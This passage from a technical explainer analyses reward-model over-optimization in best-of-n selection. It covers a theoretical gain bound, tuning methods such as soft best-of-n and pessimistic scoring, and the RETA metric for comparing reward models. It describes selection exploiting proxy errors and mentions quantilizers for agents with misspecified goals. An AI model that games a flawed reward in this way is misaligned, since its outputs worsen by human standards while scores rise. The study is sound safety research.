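Before the experiment, Aouad and colleagues derived a formula from a simple model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. A policy sees the results of M comparisons and then chooses a response, and its choices may diverge from the reference policy by at most K nats on average. Its expected gain over the reference policy is then at most

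σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Two separate limits make up this bound, and the smaller one applies.

The limit from K uses a general inequality. For any quantity f, its mean under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old mean of e^f. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the average, for some t > 0. Under the reference policy, which chooses without knowing the rewards, this excess is an ordinary normal variable, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

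gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is why even a perfect reward model gains only in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

M limits the policy's expected reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since rewards are independent, the data contain no information about any other response, and choosing an uncompared response yields only the average reward. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. The policy can at best pick the highest-reward response among them, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

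Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. The policy compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. It then chooses the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt or, if K is small, the highest-ranked response in a random subset. It ranks √(2M) responses instead of 2M, but taking the square root of a large number only halves its logarithm. For large M and K, the guaranteed gain is therefore lower than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. Label noise doesn't change the rate of growth, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

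More data therefore brings sharply diminishing returns. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit from M by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the peak height for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, using √log M and three alternatives as predictors. R² is the share of the variation in peak height that each fit explains.

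| Peak height as a linear function of | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it distinguishes much less well between √log M and log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, these two are almost linear functions of each other, with a squared correlation of about 0.998 for ten values of M spaced as in the experiment. A statistical test found no difference between them for the smallest proxies but favoured √log M for the larger proxies trained on exact labels.

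Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noisy labels. They chose the better response as the winner with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for the difference in gold scores, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted slightly better than √log M (0.954 against 0.951), though the difference was well within chance. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxies, √log M fitted slightly better (0.963 against 0.957). The choice between the two forms hardly matters within the tested range of data, but their predictions diverge when extrapolated to hundreds of millions of comparisons.

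A good fit also doesn't show that the theory describes what happened. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, but the test prompts in the experiment were all new, so the whole gain came from the proxies' ability to generalise. The probability p loosely represents this ability, but Aouad and colleagues did not measure it. The gold scores were not normally distributed either. For the four prompts the team examined, the distributions leaned towards low scores.

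The theory also doesn't predict over-optimization, because the proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. A policy that raises this estimate raises the expected gold reward by the same amount, so stronger selection can waste effort but can't lower that reward. The bound explains why the gain stops growing, but not the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, which requires a proxy with systematic errors.

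The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so increasing M also meant adding prompts, from two in the smallest training set to a thousand in the largest. More comparisons on the same few prompts might have helped much less.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model makes these curves practical to measure, but it is also a reward model trained to predict people's judgments, so it can make the same kinds of error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their experiment measures how the proxy differs from the gold labels, but not how those labels differ from what people want.

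One of their own examples shows the problem. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy picks "A sponge", the usual answer, and the gold model gives it 0.48. At n = 100, the proxy picks a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picks a sentence about potholes letting water damage vehicles, and the gold model gives this 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. (The example also shows how erratic the curve for a single prompt can be. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.)

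Errors that the two models share are especially hard to find. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy learns this preference from the gold labels, best-of-n favours long answers, and both scores rise. Only people would notice that the answers had become worse. Gao and colleagues warn that substantial correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings. Their largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model and the same GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model from a different family, which should reduce the shared errors, although their proxies still learned from its labels.

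The labels are also cleaner than human ones. Gao and colleagues labeled every pair with the gold model and added no noise. The random label errors in the later experiment are more realistic, but they are independent and average out with enough data, unlike a bias that many annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers. For both reasons, a proxy trained on real human choices would probably withstand selection less well, by human standards, than the gold curves suggest.

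Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves in the question-answering setting of *WebGPT*, which is some evidence that the shape is not peculiar to one experiment. Human judges also found an improvement there at n = 64, so selection with a reward model can improve answers as people judge them. But neither result shows where the peak lies for people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

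### Choosing how hard to select

The simplest use of such a curve is to pick n. A developer collects oracle scores once for a sample of responses, finds the n with the highest mean oracle score, and then selects responses with the reward model alone.

Khalaf and colleagues automate this search in an algorithm called HedgeTune. In terms of the curve g(u) from the first section, the best-of-n mean stops changing when

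∫ (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) g(u) du = 0, from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it. Raising n shifts weight from the lower ranks to the higher ones, and the curve peaks where this shift stops raising the expected oracle score. In the constructed case, where the peak was at n = 14, the dividing rank is 0.93. HedgeTune solves the equation numerically from pairs of proxy and oracle scores. A best-of-n curve can turn more than once, so the solution may not be the overall maximum, and it is safer to check the whole curve as well. Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on small proxies, with 44 million parameters, trained on a gold model's labels. Tuning n stopped the selection at the peak when the gold score rose and then fell, but when a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no selection.

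Based on their theory, Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. Since K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n, this makes n proportional to M, so a developer who doubles M can double n. But the rule doesn't give a starting value for n, because p is unknown and the reported fits describe the height of the peak, not its position.

Other remedies change the selection rule. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives a random draw. In the wine-stain example from the first section, ordinary best-of-8 always picked response A, which has an oracle score of 5. Soft best-of-8 with λ = 1 picks A 49% of the time and B, the best response, 22% of the time, for a mean oracle score of 6.0. Using a smaller n works better in this example,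 since ordinary best-of-4 averages 6.4.

The soft rule is attractive because it approximates the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. For a given λ, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the soft rule and this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The ideal is defined by the score, even if the score is wrong, so approaching it doesn't by itself protect against a bad reward model. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that softening reduces over-optimization when the proxy is imperfect, most of all when it is poor. Khalaf and colleagues tested the soft rule on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with a proxy that matched the true reward except in its top 5%, where it ranked responses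 in reverse. With the best λ, the soft rule achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 onwards.

Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, draws the number of samples for each prompt at random, as 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. The developer tunes only μ, which, unlike n, can take any positive value. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal policy with the same expected proxy score. The true reward still rises and then falls as μ grows, so the developer has to tune μ against an oracle as carefully as they would tune n.

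Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a second network on ordinary responses from the reference policy to reproduce the reward model's internal activations. This network is less accurate on unusual responses, so its squared error measures how unusual a response is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score to get a pessimistic score, then select the response that scores highest. On GSM8K at n = 512, selecting by the pessimistic score gave 81.1% accuracy, while ordinary best-of-n had dropped to 71.5%.

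The penalty works less well when the reward model ranks responses poorly. On BigBench-Hard, a set of hard reasoning problems, ordinary best-of-512 was right only 1.7% of the time. The pessimistic score raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and selecting the most typical response gave 22.1%. On GSM8K, by contrast, combining the reward with typicality worked better than using either alone. The right weight for the penalty thus depends on how well the reward model ranks responses on the task, and measuring that again requires an oracle.

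## The RETA metric: average oracle quality of the top-ranked fraction

A tester can compare reward models, rather than tune n for one of them, by condensing the oracle's scores into a single number per model. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed such a metric, RETA, short for "Reliable at η". It averages the oracle's scores over the top-ranked fraction η of responses.

### Definition and a calculation by hand

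The calculation has four steps.

1. The reference policy writes a pool of responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model ranks the pool, and the tester keeps the fraction η with the highest scores.
3. The tester averages the oracle's scores for the responses kept and divides by the oracle's average for the whole pool.
4. The tester repeats this for every prompt and averages the ratios.

For very large pools, the average in step 3 is the top-η mean T(η). With m for the prompt's mean oracle score,

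RETA(η) = average over prompts of T(η)/m.

A value of 1 means that the reward model selects no better than a random draw.

The table covers the wine-stain question from the first section and an easy question about boiling an egg. For each question, it lists the oracle's scores in the order the reward model ranks the responses. Both sets of scores are invented.

| Reward model's rank | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | Mean |
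|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Boiled egg | 8 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The top quarter of eight responses is the top two. For the wine stain question, these two have an average quality of 7, compared with 5 for all eight responses, so the ratio is 7/5 = 1.4. For the egg question, the top two also average 7, but all eight average 8, so the ratio is 7/8 = 0.875. RETA(1/4) is the average of the two ratios, about 1.14. The reward model looks useful overall, although the two responses it ranks highest on the egg question are worse than average.

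### The limit theorem

Eight responses are too few to estimate RETA well. The top two of eight random draws have an average rank of about 0.83 in the reference policy's full distribution, whereas the top quarter of that distribution has an average rank of 0.875. With 256 responses, the top quarter of the draws averages 0.874, which almost removes the discrepancy. The theorem of Chen and colleagues concerns the value the estimate approaches as the pool grows. A later section covers how well a finite pool estimates RETA.

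Let θ be the reward score that a fraction η of the reference policy's responses reach. As the pool grows, the expected oracle average of the top-η subset approaches

T(η) = E[oracle score | reward score ≥ θ].

The theorem requires the oracle's scores to be bounded, as they are on a scale from 1 to 10. It also requires the quantile function, which gives θ for each η, to be continuous at the chosen η.

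The proof uses the probability that a given response makes the top-η subset. In a small pool, this depends on which other responses are sampled. In a large pool, the cutoff score settles at θ, so a response scoring above θ almost certainly gets in and one scoring below almost certainly doesn't. Each response therefore contributes its full oracle score or nothing, and dividing the total by η gives the average oracle score of responses above θ. The few responses close to the cutoff could still fall on either side, but they barely affect the average because oracle scores are bounded.

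The quantile function jumps where the reward scores have a gap. This shouldn't matter much in practice, since only a vanishing share of a large subset can come from the wrong side of the gap. Ties are a bigger problem. Suppose 10% of responses score 2, another 30% score exactly 1, and η is 1/4. The formula then averages over 40% of the responses, while an actual top quarter includes only half of the tied ones. Different responses seldom tie, though, because reward models output numbers with many decimal places.

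### A best-of-n mean is an average of top-η means

RETA is closely related to the best-of-n curve. Suppose we draw n ≥ 2 responses from the reference policy, and call the one the reward model ranks first the winner and the one it ranks second the runner-up. Given where the runner-up ranks among all the responses the policy writes, the winner is a random draw from the responses that rank above the runner-up. If those responses make up a fraction η of the policy's output, the winner's expected oracle score is T(η).

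The runner-up's position varies from one set of n samples to the next. The fraction of the distribution above it has the same distribution as the second-smallest of n uniform random numbers, which is the Beta(2, n−1) distribution. Hence

best-of-n mean = ∫ n(n−1) η (1−η)^(n−2) T(η) dη, from 0 to 1.

The same result follows from the first section's formula, the integral of n u^(n−1) g(u). The integral of g over the top fraction η is ηT(η), so substituting u = 1−η and integrating by parts replaces g with ηT(η) and the weight n(1−η)^(n−1) with n(n−1)(1−η)^(n−2). The boundary terms vanish for n ≥ 2.

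The average η under this weight is 2/(n+1), which is 0.18 for n = 10 and 0.02 for n = 100. As n grows, the weight moves steadily towards smaller fractions, so the best-of-n mean can fall only if the top-η mean T(η) falls somewhere as η shrinks.

Both measures depend only on how the reward model orders the responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues stress that any strictly increasing transformation of the reward scores leaves the best-of-n result unchanged. A tester can therefore compare a reward model whose scores run from −3 to 3 with one whose scores run from 0 to 100. The oracle's scale does affect RETA, as the sections on the normaliser explain.

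### Why RETA(1/4) is a mild test

Chen and colleagues use η = 1/4 for their main comparisons, which applies only about as much selection pressure as best-of-10, or 1.4 nats. In the constructed case where 1% of responses were faulty, quality peaked at n = 14, so a test at this pressure does not reach the point where quality starts to fall.

The same selection pressure can still produce different quality. The reward model ranks a draw from the top quarter above a random response 87.5% of the time. Beirami and colleagues show that the corresponding win rate for best-of-n is at most n/(n+1), a limit it practically reaches when responses rarely repeat. Best-of-7 therefore achieves the same 87.5%, with a KL divergence of only 1.09 nats. If the oracle's score rises linearly with rank, T(1/4) equals the best-of-7 mean exactly. In the constructed case without faults, where quality rises faster near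 the top, T(1/4) is 0.76, the same as the best-of-6 mean.

At equal pressure, best-of-n can also be more exposed to a rare fault than the top-η mean. The highest ranks have a weight of 1/η in the top-η mean and n in the best-of-n mean. For the same KL divergence, n is roughly 2.7/η − 1, so best-of-n gives those ranks up to 2.7 times as much weight. The next table applies this to the constructed case with faulty responses.

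| η | Pressure (nats) | n with about the same pressure | Faulty share of the top η | Chance that best-of-n picks a faulty response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.39 | 10 | 4% | 9.6% |
| 1/16 | 2.77 | 42 | 16% | 34% |
| 1/64 | 4.16 | 173 | 64% | 82% |
| 1/256 | 5.55 | 695 | 100% | 99.9% |

RETA gives the highest ranks the same weight as best-of-100 only when η is 1/100. A developer who plans to use best-of-100 should therefore not rely on RETA(1/4), or even on an η chosen by matching KL divergence alone.

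### The RETA curve and what a downturn means

Chen and colleagues also plot RETA for 15 values of η and call the result the RETA curve. The horizontal axis is −log₂ η, so each step to the right halves the fraction and adds log 2 = 0.69 nats of selection pressure. For a reliable reward model, the curve should rise from left to right, because stricter selection should produce better responses. For the two invented prompts, the curve instead falls from 1.17 at η = 1/2 to 1.14 at 1/4 and exactly 1 at 1/8.

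When η shrinks slightly, the tester drops the responses at the lower edge of the top fraction. T(η) rises if these are worse on average than the ones that remain, and falls if they are better. A downturn therefore shows that the reward model ranks some good responses below worse ones within the top fraction, so g(u) must fall somewhere in that range.

A peak in T(η) doesn't show that all the responses in that top fraction are bad. In the constructed case, T(η) is highest at η of about 8%, although only the top 1% of responses is faulty. As η falls from 8% to 1%, the responses removed are good, so the faulty ones make up a growing share of the rest and lower the average.

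Gui, Shao and colleagues found such a fall in quality among the top-ranked answers in real data. They measured the tail excess, which subtracts the prompt's mean from the top-η mean, whereas RETA divides by the prompt's mean. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and a reward model from the Tulu 3 project ranked them. When the reward model was given both the problem and the answer, the top 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When it was given only the answer, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six points lower by n = 256.

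The missing problem text doesn't fully explain this failure. With the text masked but its place in the chat format preserved, the top 1% of responses were again 4.9 points better than average. The researchers suspect that the changed format played a part. The example also shows that the same reward model can pass or fail at the top of its ranking depending on how the tester presents the responses.

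Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer use the curve to find the η with the highest RETA, then draw a random response from that top fraction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) calls this approach a "quantilizer", which its researcher Jessica Taylor had proposed for agents whose goals may be misspecified. Taylor showed that the expected cost of drawing from the top fraction η is at most 1/η times that of the original distribution, whatever the cost is and however badly the score reflects it, so drawing from the top 10% can at most multiply the expected cost by ten.

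The guarantee limits harm but doesn't ensure the best response. In the constructed case, the best top fraction has a mean quality of 0.88, but a developer who knew g(u) could skip the faulty top 1% and draw from the 1% just below it, which has a mean quality of 1.6. A developer who only picks the best point on the RETA curve wouldn't find this option, because every top fraction includes the highest ranks.

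### What dividing by the mean achieves

Some prompts get good answers from almost any language model and others get poor ones. Without a correction, every reward model would score higher on a benchmark of easy prompts than on one of hard prompts. RETA's denominator, which Chen and colleagues call the normaliser, is meant to remove this effect.

They tested the normaliser using perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. For each prompt, they averaged the perplexity of its responses, then fitted a smooth curve of the metric against that average. The metric fell as perplexity rose, but adding the normaliser made the curve flatter. They drew both plots with a vertical range of 10% above and below the mean, so the flattening isn't an effect of the axes.

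This supports making some correction, but not necessarily division. Subtracting the prompt's mean would also remove general differences in quality, and the ablation compares division only with no correction. When all reward models rank the same pools, easy and hard prompts affect them all alike, so the normaliser matters because it changes how much each prompt counts. One extra point of oracle score adds 1/m to a prompt's ratio, so a gain on the wine-stain question, with a mean of 5, counts 1.6 times as much as the same gain on the egg question, with a mean of 8. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, leaving out the normaliser produced a very similar, though not identical, order of reward models.

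The mean also limits how high the ratio can go. Because the scale ends at 10, no reward model can get a ratio above 1.25 for the egg question. On the main benchmark of Chen and colleagues, even the oracle's own ranking has a RETA(1/4) of only 1.18, so a value of 1.06 is better than it looks.

### A different zero can reverse the order

Dividing T(η) by m makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as weight or income, but a grade from 1 to 10 has no natural zero. If the same judge graded from 0 to 9 instead, the grades would mean the same thing, yet the ratio would change from T(η)/m to (T(η) − 1)/(m − 1).

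This can change which of two reward models looks better. Suppose a second reward model ranks the same two pools. Its top two responses for the wine stain have oracle scores of 7 and 4, an average of 5.5, and its top two for the egg have scores of 10 and 9, an average of 9.5.

| RETA(1/4) | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 10 | (7/5 + 7/8)/2 = 1.138 | (5.5/5 + 9.5/8)/2 = 1.144 |
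| Scores from 0 to 9 | (6/4 + 6/7)/2 = 1.179 | (4.5/4 + 8.5/7)/2 = 1.170 |

The second model leads on the first scale and the first model leads on the other, although the responses and the oracle's assessment of them are the same. Subtracting a point shrinks the smaller denominator proportionally more (5 to 4, compared with 8 to 7), which gives more weight to the wine-stain question, where the first model does better. The margins are small, but so are those between real reward models. The two best on the main benchmark of Chen and colleagues are 0.002 apart.

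Shifting every score by the same amount can't reorder reward models if every prompt has the same mean score, because all gains then count equally both before and after the shift. The risk of reordering grows as the means differ more. A tester can easily check for it by subtracting one point from every score and recalculating RETA.

The problem is worse for other oracles. Chen and colleagues note that one could score each response 1 for a win against GPT-4's answer, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the mean is −0.4 and the top quarter averages −0.2, selection has helped, yet the ratio is 0.5. Gao and colleagues shifted their gold scores to a mean of zero, so the ratio would be meaningless. An oracle that marks answers right or wrong has a natural zero, but it lets the hardest prompts dominate. If 2% of answers are correct and the reward model puts all of them in its top quarter, the ratio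 is 4. If 80% are correct, even a perfect ranking achieves only 1.25, and if none are, the ratio is undefined.

### Two measures that don't depend on the zero

Both alternatives start from the gain, T(η) − m, which is the tail excess of Gui, Shao and colleagues. Adding a constant to every score leaves the gain unchanged. To make prompts comparable, a tester can then divide the gain by another quantity that such a shift leaves unchanged.

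One option is to divide the gain by the standard deviation of the oracle's scores for that prompt, which measures how much the responses differ in quality. The constructed case already used these units. For η = 1/4, the result cannot exceed √3 (about 1.73), and a perfect ranking of normally distributed scores gives about 1.27.

The other option is the gain the oracle would achieve by selecting the top fraction with its own scores. The result is 0 for a random draw and 100% for a perfect ranking. For the wine stain, the oracle would select the responses scoring 9 and 7, a gain of 3. For the egg, it would select those scoring 10 and 9, a gain of 1.5.

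| Average over the two prompts, η = 1/4 | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gain in oracle standard deviations | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Share of the oracle's own gain | 0% | 58% |

The second model does better in all three rows, on either scale. The first model's share is 0% because it captures two thirds of the possible gain on the wine stain and loses the same proportion on the egg. The two models nearly tie on RETA because it gives less weight to the easy question, where they differ most.

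The share of the oracle's gain also corrects for stricter selection when a tester varies η. Under a perfect ranking, the gain in standard deviations keeps growing as η shrinks, so a rising curve may reflect only the stricter selection. In the constructed case without faults, the share is 60% at every η. When 1% of responses are faulty, it is 56% at η = 1/4 and about zero at η = 1/64.

Neither measure works well when a prompt's responses are all about equally good, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the oracle's scores can produce huge values. These errors also inflate the oracle's gain, because the oracle selects the responses it happens to overrate, which makes the reward model's share look too small. Adding up the gains over all prompts before dividing reduces the first problem. In the example, this gives 1/4.5 = 22% for the first model and 2/4.5 = 44% for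 the second.

Both measures also assume that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordered grades as evenly spaced numbers can systematically reverse estimated effects, and that more data doesn't fix this. It recommends a statistical model that estimates both the spacing between grades and how severely each judge grades.

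The choice of scale can also change the judgments themselves. Across six benchmarks, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models' grades for open-ended answers are not fully consistent across numerical scales. Agreement with people was highest on a scale from 0 to 5 and lowest on one from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scale is close to the one Chen and colleagues used. If the oracle grades the responses again on a new scale, it may therefore rank them differently, and no choice of denominator can correct this.

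## Ten reward models measured with RETA

Chen and colleagues used RETA to compare ten reward models on everyday requests for help and then on a smaller set of two-turn conversations. They also tested the same models with several other measures, including pairwise accuracy, so their results show how much a tester gains by judging the top-ranked responses.

### How they built the benchmark

The prompts come from the test portion of Anthropic-Helpful, a public collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. To get a varied set, Chen and colleagues picked 100 prompts with a determinantal point process, which draws a set at random with probability proportional to the determinant of its members' similarity matrix. For two prompts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². This is 0.99 when s is 0.1 but 0.19 when s is 0.9, so the process seldom picks near-duplicates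 together.

The reference policy was Llama2-7B-Chat, which Chen and colleagues chose because the pretrained version had difficulty writing good responses. The chat model generated 256 responses to each prompt, or 25,600 in total. The oracle was GPT-4 Turbo, which received the prompt, a reference answer and the response, and gave a single grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and helpfulness. Ten grades were averaged for each response. This cost almost nothing extra, because each grade is one token long and nearly all the expense is in processing the input text.

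The labels cost $199.30, or about 0.8 cents per response. Chen and colleagues estimate that labeling the responses would have cost $61.40 with Claude 3 Sonnet and $10 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Testing an eleventh reward model on the same pool would need no new labels.

### The ten models

Five of the models were public. Chen and colleagues selected them from the high-ranking entries of RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark, and limited the choice to models with at most 7 billion parameters that can score a response without comparing it to another. Ai2's *RewardBench* listed one of them, Starling-7B, among its overall top five at launch.

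All of these models are old. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), the smallest of the five, dates from February 2023, and Berkeley-Nest's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* (2023) from November of that year. The results are therefore of little help in choosing a reward model today and are more useful for comparing measures.

Chen and colleagues trained the other five. They trained RMv1-7B, RMv2-7B and RMv3-7B from the pretrained Llama2-7B on about 43,000 comparisons in Anthropic-Helpful, with different learning rates, batch sizes and text lengths. RM5H-7B has the same settings as RMv3-7B, but it has five output layers, or heads, and averages their scores. Each training step updated only two of the five heads, chosen at random, to reduce overfitting. RMEns-3x7B is an ensemble that combines the scores of RMv1, RMv2 and RMv3.

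### Results

The table lists the models in order of RETA(1/4), next to three kinds of pairwise accuracy and a win rate.

- Test accuracy uses the human choices in the test portion of Anthropic-Helpful.
- Accuracy on fresh pairs uses two new responses from a Llama model to each of many prompts from the training portion, with GPT-4 as the judge.
- Accuracy on pool pairs uses every pair among the benchmark's 256 responses to a prompt, again with GPT-4 as the judge.
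- For the win rate, Chen and colleagues took the 64 responses that a reward model ranked highest for each prompt and asked GPT-4 whether each was better than GPT-4's own answer.

The share of the oracle's gain is calculated from the RETA values. It divides a model's excess over 1 by the oracle's excess, 0.1840.

| Model | Test accuracy | Fresh pairs | Pool pairs | RETA(1/4) | Share of oracle's gain | Win rate |
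|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's own ranking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.1840 | 100% | 52.93% |
| Starling-7B | 70.64% | 77.67% | 77.38% | 1.0626 | 34.0% | 32.88% |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.68% | 72.91% | 76.68% | 1.0608 | 33.0% | 30.61% |
| RMv1-7B | 74.95% | 73.52% | 73.30% | 1.0567 | 30.8% | 30.78% |
| RM5H-7B | 74.32% | 69.28% | 76.20% | 1.0563 | 30.6% | 29.95% |
| RMEns-3x7B | 74.84% | 73.44% | 73.55% | 1.0555 | 30.2% | 30.51% |
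| RMv3-7B | 71.46% | 68.49% | 73.82% | 1.0545 | 29.6% | 30.01% |
| RMv2-7B | 74.69% | 72.60% | 71.64% | 1.0541 | 29.4% | 30.45% |
| Ziya-7B | 65.72% | 68.92% | 72.01% | 1.0390 | 21.2% | 27.64% |
| RAFT-3B | 83.34% | 60.80% | 42.77% | 1.0363 | 19.7% | 27.26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.21% | 63.01% | 42.48% | 1.0322 | 17.5% | 27.09% |

Small differences in RETA reflect larger differences in how well the models select responses. If a prompt's responses average 7 points, the top quarter would average 7.44 when ranked by Starling, 7.23 when ranked by Pythia and 8.29 when ranked by the oracle. All ten models select better than chance, but the best captures only about a third of the possible gain and the worst about a sixth.

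Differences in the third decimal place probably mean little. RMv1, RMv2 and RMv3 have the same base model and training data, yet their RETA values span 0.0026. The gap between Starling and Deberta is smaller than that, at 0.0018. The bottom three models are at least 0.015 below the other seven, which is about six times the span of RMv1 to RMv3.

### The most accurate model ranks ninth

RAFT-3B has a test accuracy of 83.34%, more than eight points above the next model, yet it ranks ninth of ten on RETA and on the win rate. Starling-7B ranks eighth on test accuracy and first on RETA.

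Chen and colleagues suspect data leakage, meaning that RAFT-3B's training data included some of the test pairs. The model's documentation, Hugging Face's *Reward model for HH-RLHF*, makes this more plausible because it lists the first 6,275 pairs of the test set as training data. The developers tested the model on the rest of the test set, about 5,000 pairs after they discarded the longest texts, and it was right 75.48% of the time. *RAFT* (2023), the paper for which they trained the model, reports 75.79% for the best model of this size and 81.73% for one with 13 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues measured 83.34% for RAFT-3B, which is higher than all three figures.

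The developers deliberately added the test pairs to the training data to make the reward model more reliable for evaluating language models on the remaining prompts. But neither source shows how many of those 6,275 pairs Chen and colleagues later used in their own test, so leakage remains a conjecture. If half of the pairs in their test came from the 6,275, and RAFT-3B got 75.5% of the other half right, it must have got about 91% right on the pairs it had trained on. That is a large jump for a reward model trained for a single pass through its comparisons, though it helped that the developers had first fine-tuned the base model for two passes on the preferred responses from the same pairs.

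Leakage could explain the size of RAFT-3B's lead in test accuracy, but not the whole contrast with its RETA ranking. At 75.5% accuracy, the model would still rank first on test accuracy, though narrowly, and ninth on RETA. Chen and colleagues measured 71.68% for Deberta-0.3B, while OpenAssistant reports 69.25% on its own validation split of the Anthropic data, so Chen and colleagues' test pairs may also have been slightly easier.

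Test accuracy and RETA differ in more than the part of the ranking they examine. The test pairs contain replies from earlier systems, not from Llama2-7B-Chat, and people judged them, not GPT-4. A reward model may do well on the kind of reply it was trained on and worse elsewhere. When RAFT-3B's developers repeated the training for another project, the new model was right on 77.6% of pairs from the Anthropic data but only 69.4% and 64.2% on two other preference datasets. (It did about as well there as models trained on those datasets, so part of the drop may reflect harder or noisier comparisons.)

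The low RETA also matters when researchers use such a model as a gold reward model. *RAFT* did this with the 3-billion-parameter version in a small over-optimization experiment, with smaller reward models as proxies. It also found this version overconfident, since people agreed with it less often than it predicted on the pairs where its confidence was highest. A model that captures a fifth of GPT-4's gain would be a poor substitute for GPT-4 as an oracle, at least on Llama2-7B-Chat's responses.

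### Accuracy on fresh pairs predicts the win rate as well as RETA does

Chen and colleagues treat the win rate as the ground truth and point out that RETA agrees with it. Rank correlation makes the comparison exact. Order the ten models by one measure and again by the win rate, and let d be the difference between a model's two positions. The correlation is then

1 − (sum of d²)/165,

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The oracle's own row is left out.

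| Measure | Sum of d² | Rank correlation with win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fresh pairs | 10 | 0.94 |
| RETA(1/4) | 16 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on pool pairs | 48 | 0.71 |
| Test accuracy | 130 | 0.21 |

RETA agrees with the win rate far better than test accuracy does. But this agreement is partly built in, because RETA and the win rate are both computed from the same 64 responses per prompt and rely on GPT-4's judgment. Chen and colleagues describe the win rate as a variant of RETA that is scored differently.

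Accuracy on fresh pairs covers other prompts and responses, so it lacks this advantage. It also gives no special weight to top-ranked responses, yet it matches the win rate at least as well. So for these ten models, most of the improvement over test accuracy seems to come from using new responses and GPT-4's verdicts, and little from looking only at top-ranked responses.

The top of the ranking can still matter, because the win rate averages over a quarter of all responses. In the constructed case, a fault in 1% of responses lowered the top-quarter mean by only 0.06 standard deviations, so a reward model with such a fault would do almost as well on the win rate as one without it. To show that RETA detects something accuracy misses, an experiment would need a measure based on stricter selection, such as the win rate of the top few responses.

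Chen and colleagues object to fresh pairs because they cost about $335, 1.68 times as much as the RETA benchmark, but they did not subsample. At the same price per response, $335 pays for about 43,000 responses, or 21,500 pairs. With RETA's budget of $199.30, a tester could label 12,800 pairs and measure an accuracy near 70% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The labels are as reusable as RETA's, because the correct order of each pair doesn't depend on the reward model being tested.

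The paper also objects to accuracy on pool pairs because Ziya-7B scores 72% there, close to most of the better models, but does poorly on RETA and the win rate. It suggests that a measure covering the whole ranking can miss how a model treats the responses it considers good. This may be right, but pool-pair accuracy still puts Ziya seventh, only one place above its position on the win rate. Most of the disagreement comes from RMv1, which drops from second to sixth, and RM5H, which rises from seventh to third.

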